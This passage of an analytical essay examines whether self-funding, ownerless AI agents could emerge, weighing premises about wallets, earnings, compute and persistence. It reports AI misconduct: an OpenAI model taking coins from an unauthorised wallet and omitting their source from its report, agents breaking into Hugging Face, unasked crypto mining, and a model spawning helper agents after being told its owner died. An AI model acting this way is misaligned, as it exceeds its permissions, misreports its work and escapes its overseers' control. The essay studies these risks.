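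Qu and colleagues consider agents that meet all these conditions possible in the near term. Dean Ball calls them inevitable in the Hyperdimensional essay. Allen and colleagues deny that a wallet makes an agent independent, but their survey's summary lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency.

### Software can hold money

This premise has the best support. aixbt and Lobstar Wilde both sent real payments from their wallets, and any program can create a private key without giving a name. A developer may not have to set up the wallet, because, as Marino and Juels point out, an agent could write its own tools for using a blockchain. They also note that some safety tests for self-replication already check whether a model can set up a bitcoin wallet.

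An agent that kept ether in a wallet and had the only copy of the key would fully satisfy the premise, and secure enclaves make that technically possible. One objection is that people usually keep a copy of the key. Marino and Juels also concede that exchanges can identify customers and stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens. These points concern how securely an agent holds its money.

The premise alone establishes very little, however. As Allen and colleagues argue, someone can still switch off an agent's server even when the agent has a full wallet.

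### Attracting money is easier than earning it

Truth Terminal shows that a model's posts can attract millions of dollars on paper, at least when a person selects the posts. The best example of an agent earning money is Pip, the iLands agent that emailed a philosopher. According to newmoney, Pip wrote in its email that it had about two and a half months before it would go dormant. If Pip received all of the $70 from its two customers, the money would have extended that time to about a year at the platform's average cost.

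The main objection is that agents have few customers. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* lists 96,056 services with measured use. It values their calls over the 30 days to 2 December 2026 at $74,931, or about 78 cents per service. That figure is the number of calls multiplied by the advertised price, so the sellers may have received less. Many of the sellers are also presumably ordinary companies rather than agents. Even if agents had received all the money, it would have paid to run only about 100 of them continuously for those 30 days, at one dollar an hour each.

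The market could grow much larger. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a vast economy of trading agents to emerge without anyone planning it and to be "highly permeable", meaning closely connected to the human economy. But such an economy could consist entirely of agents spending their owners' money, and it would bring more competitors as well as more customers.

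Qu and colleagues accept that covering costs is too hard at present, but argue that an agent need not be profitable at everything or all the time, and that falling costs will make more kinds of work profitable. One profitable niche would be enough in principle, but other operators can copy it with the same model, and falling costs help them just as much. If competition pushes pay down to subsistence level, as Ball expects, an agent could break even but would have no reserve against a theft or a bad month and no surplus to pay for copies of itself.

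Whether an agent can survive on occasional profits depends on how much it spends while idle. Suppose it earns $900 and spends $700 in one month out of every six. The $200 surplus covers the five idle months if each costs $30, but not if each costs $50. While idle, the agent still has to check for work, and each check may require a paid call to the model. Qu and colleagues' answer therefore shows that an agent could survive on irregular income, but the published accounts don't show one doing so.

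Crime might be more profitable. Ball guesses that many ownerless agents would turn to it, and Qu and colleagues worry that an agent pursuing revenue could drift into it. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that the security company Symantec found criminals had designed an agent to sustain itself by theft. Its victims paid for the computing, but its human operators still ran the campaign.

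It is well established that AI agents can attract money, but whether they can earn enough to support themselves remains unproven. The argument depends on such earnings, because gifts and memecoin booms don't provide a dependable income.

### Money can buy computing

Qu and colleagues name several services that accept cryptocurrency for model calls or cloud computing, including OpenRouter. Automaton's agents buy these services from Conway Cloud. According to Ball, such purchases matter because most software costs almost nothing to run again, but a large language model uses a noticeable amount of computing every time. He considers this need for computing the only built-in limit on how far agents can multiply.

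A sceptic could reply that a human was still involved, only less visibly. The automatic purchase depended on an identified customer who could lose access. Conway had accounts with the companies that made the models, and for a while Sigil Wen's personal credit cards paid for the servers.

This objection holds for the strongest closed models, which an unidentified agent can use only as long as an intermediary will resell access. It is weaker for openly released models, which several companies may offer to run. The premise holds for modest amounts of computing, but a few companies or governments could greatly weaken it by requiring identity checks. The first premise is harder to weaken because nobody can stop a program from generating a key.

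### Keeping going when conditions change

The best evidence for this premise comes from agents that weren't trying to support themselves. OpenAI's agents carried on for days after Hugging Face locked them out in July 2026. This is real persistence, but for days rather than years, and OpenAI provided the computers.

Qu and colleagues describe two obstacles that they conclude scaling alone won't solve. An agent builds on its own earlier output, so a small mistake can spread through everything that follows. When it changes its own instructions or memory, it can also break something that used to work.

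Small differences in daily reliability matter a lot over a year. If an agent has a 99% chance each day of avoiding a fault it can't repair, its chance of lasting 365 days is 2.6%. At 99.9% a day, the chance is 69%. This calculation oversimplifies by assuming that every day carries the same independent risk, but it shows why a successful week is weak evidence that an agent will last a year.

The known cases suggest that agents still need people for repairs. Lobstar Wilde sat idle after a crash until Nik Pash noticed, and Spore.fun's programmers had to redesign its token launches. Newer models may do better, and ordinary software can restart a crashed program automatically. But a restart wouldn't have helped the agent that spent two weeks preparing proposals that had no recipient, because it was running normally. The premise that agents can keep themselves running without people is about as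 weak as the premise that they can earn enough.

### Who would release one

Ball writes that he has met people, some "quite well-resourced", who told him they intend to release swarms of ownerless agents. Some see this as performance art, and others believe computation can never be unsafe. He doesn't name them, and many people announce plans they never carry out. Still, the developers of tee_hee_he locked themselves out of an account for a week, so the intention is believable.

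An obvious objection is that most developers would rather keep control. Qu and colleagues answer that agents often fail because a platform suspends an account or changes its rules, so an agent that depends on no single platform should bring its developer more reliable profits. But a developer can spread an agent across several hosts for this reason and still keep the key. Giving up the key would not make the agent more reliable and could cost her the income. Qu and colleagues also expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. The projects they cite as partial attempts are consistent with this, since Andy Ayrey kept control of Truth Terminal's wallet and Spore.fun's developers had a kill switch.

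They also answer that some people will release agents as experiments, as happened with early Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the free software project GNU. This is more convincing, since one determined person is enough. But volunteers and companies ran and repaired those systems for years at their own expense. Unless an agent had similar sponsors, it would have to earn enough to cover its costs from the start.

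Qu and colleagues also doubt that legal liability would prevent a release, because someone who acts anonymously or out of conviction may not fear a lawsuit. That is probably true of the person who releases the agent, but the agent's hosts and model suppliers can be found and have money to lose, so liability could still deter them from serving it.

It is therefore very likely that somebody will try. Whether the agent then survives depends on the premises about earning and adapting.

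### Models that look for money unasked

An agent might also set itself up to earn money, but Automaton and the iLands agents provide little evidence about this because people built them to look for income. Marino and Juels distinguish between agents that developers equip to use cryptocurrency and agents that learn to use it on their own. They think the second kind is plausible because money helps with almost any goal. A model could therefore seek money as a step towards something else, making money what AI researchers call an instrumental goal.

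*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers linked to Alibaba, reports that a model in training began mining cryptocurrency on their computers without being instructed to. It calls the behaviour a side effect of training and mentions no earnings, no wallet belonging to the model and no attempt to pay for computing. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the event to an old warning that powerful AI systems would share certain instrumental goals whatever their overall purpose. The title of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) makes it sound more like a bid for independence than the paper does.

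*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a clearer and more recent case, in which an OpenAI research model was updating a trading app on 26 June 2026. To test the app, the model needed coins on Sepolia, a practice version of Ethereum where coins have almost no value. It failed to get free ones and used coins from a wallet it had no permission to use. *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* (Tom's Guide) adds that the model briefly considered the ethics, decided the coins were effectively abandoned, and left their source out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the incident only on 25 September and concluded that a model may decide for itself that an action is harmless and go ahead without the owner's consent.

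Here, a model obtained money without being told to, which gives some support to part of the premise about self-starting agents. But the model spent the coins on fees for the task OpenAI had given it. Neither article mentions the model trying to save money or stay running.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face also acted for the sake of a task. The AI news site Transformer explains that they broke in because this was a good way to achieve the goal OpenAI had set. Ball observes that they didn't copy their weights, the numbers that make up a model, or try to obtain replacement computing. Both steps would have made sense if they had been trying to survive a shutdown. This is some evidence against a general drive to survive, but OpenAI was already giving the agents the computing they needed, so they had little reason to look for another supplier unless they expected to lose that access.

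One informal experiment did include that threat. According to a Korean article from OhmyNews, a programmer called Vechen claimed on X in November 2026 that he had told several models their owner had died and they needed nobody's permission. By his account, one of them, Gemini 4 Neon, checked the bank balance and when its subscription would end. It then opened a cryptocurrency wallet, started about 40 helper agents and won roughly $5 in online contests within 30 hours.

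Running even one agent for 30 hours at one dollar an hour would cost $30, so the prize money probably didn't cover the real cost. The wording was also a strong hint, and the model ran in software that Vechen had written to let agents schedule their own work and change their own code. According to the article, he meant that the agent stopped when he cut its connections. But the English sentence it quotes ends with "none of it worked", which could equally mean that cutting them didn't stop the agent.

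The only evidence for this is Vechen's own account. If others reproduced the result with neutral wording and ordinary software, it would be much stronger evidence of self-starting agents than the mining incident is.

### What "inevitable" can mean

Ball's argument that self-sovereign agents are inevitable doesn't depend on these incidents. He argues that businesses want some of the abilities such an agent needs, and that others come with greater intelligence and longer tasks. An agent with a long-term objective, conscious or not, may then find it useful to protect its money, passwords and copies, because losing them would prevent it from reaching the objective. Better training might make some companies' models less likely to behave this way, but nobody can impose it on every AI company.

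He expects such agents soon but gives no date, so a year without them would not prove him wrong, though a decade without them would contradict his timing. He also allows that independence may not be very profitable, in which case there would be few such agents.

His strongest argument is the number of attempts. If each released agent had one chance in 1,000 of lasting a year, 5,000 independent releases would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one survivor. But if they all failed for the same reason, such as a lack of customers, later releases would do no better than the first. This second case looks closer to what happened in 2026, when agents had cheap computing and wallets, and sometimes did good work, but didn't attract enough buyers. That obstacle may not last, but the evidence so far doesn't justify the word "inevitable".

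### Harm that doesn't require self-funding

Marino and Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency opens three new routes to harm:

- Autonomy: people may be unable to halt or reverse what an agent does on a blockchain, whether it made a mistake, followed a criminal's orders or pursued a badly chosen goal.
- Anonymity: addresses carry no names, so investigators may not be able to trace the harm to an agent. They may not even realise that software caused it, which would also make it hard to measure how common such harm is.
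- Automaticity: a smart contract can pay people as soon as they meet an agreed condition, so an agent can hire helpers who don't trust it or know that it is software.

In their pyramid-scheme example, investigators also struggle to find the agent, and the proceeds can pay people to do further harm.

None of these routes requires an agent to cover its costs or operate without an owner. A subsidised agent with a wallet and a careless operator could cause all three kinds of harm. Because the routes depend mainly on software being able to hold money, the best established of the five premises, these harms could occur well before self-funding agents exist.

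Marino and Juels acknowledge that critics may see these as familiar blockchain harms now caused by AI agents, but reply that agents can work at great scale, make mistakes and pursue instrumental goals. The point about scale is strong, because one operator could run thousands of agents. The route Marino and Juels call autonomy is less specific to AI, since a person can deploy the same contract. In Allen and colleagues' terms, the contract has the execution autonomy, and someone can still switch off the agent that wrote it. Automaticity also has a practical limit, because the contract needs a reliable way to check that the helper has done the work.

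Marino and Juels would go further and treat the ability to use cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability, one that suggests a model could cause great harm. But nearly any model that can run code can probably create a wallet, so this label wouldn't separate the more dangerous models from the others. A more informative test would be whether a model can protect its money from thieves and use it to buy computing power.

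### Three senses of "precursor"

The cases support different senses of the word "precursor". A precursor can be an early form that develops into the later thing, as the first version of a program becomes the second. It can also be a demonstration that one component works, which doesn't show that the whole will. In the weakest sense, a precursor only resembles the later thing.

| Case | Best description | Reason |
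|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Demonstration of a component | A model's text attracted large gifts, although people chose the posts and controlled the wallet |
| ai16z and Zerebro | Resemblance | Promoters described independent agents, but people managed ai16z's money and allegedly Zerebro's |
| aixbt and Lobstar Wilde | Demonstration of a component | Agents sent real payments, including disastrous ones |
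| tee_hee_he | Demonstration of a component | A program kept its developers out of an account for a week |
| Spore.fun | Demonstration of a component | Software created and funded new agents by rule, but every descendant stopped |
| Automaton | Possible early form | Its code is public and its purpose is self-funding, but nobody has published audited earnings |
| Pip | Demonstration of a component | An agent found paying customers, with help from a viral post |
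| OpenAI's model on Sepolia | Demonstration of a component | A model obtained money unasked, but only for its task |
| The model in *Let It Flow* | Resemblance | It mined cryptocurrency unasked, but the paper reports no income and no purchase of computing |

If these agents are precursors of self-funding AI, later agents should inherit their design and come closer to covering their costs. Some later agents do reuse earlier software, such as Spore.fun's, which ran on the framework behind ai16z's bots. That framework gave Spore.fun a way to build agents that post and use wallets, but Spore.fun's income still came from people buying tokens. Automaton is the best candidate for a precursor because anyone can build on its code. Published income and costs for a series of versions would show whether it is getting closer to funding itself.

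Qu and colleagues call Truth Terminal a partial form of self-sovereign agent. They write that most existing agents of this kind depend on issuing memecoins, which makes them fragile. A more capable model could write better posts, but it couldn't make public attention last. Truth Terminal's way of raising money is therefore unlikely to become a stable business.

The first self-funding agent may instead come from ordinary commercial software. Companies are already building agents that work for longer, pay suppliers and serve customers, because these abilities benefit the agents' owners. An agent that had regular customers and paid its own bills could become ownerless if its operator died or forgot about it. The translation agent became ownerless this way, without ever having a token or a social media following.
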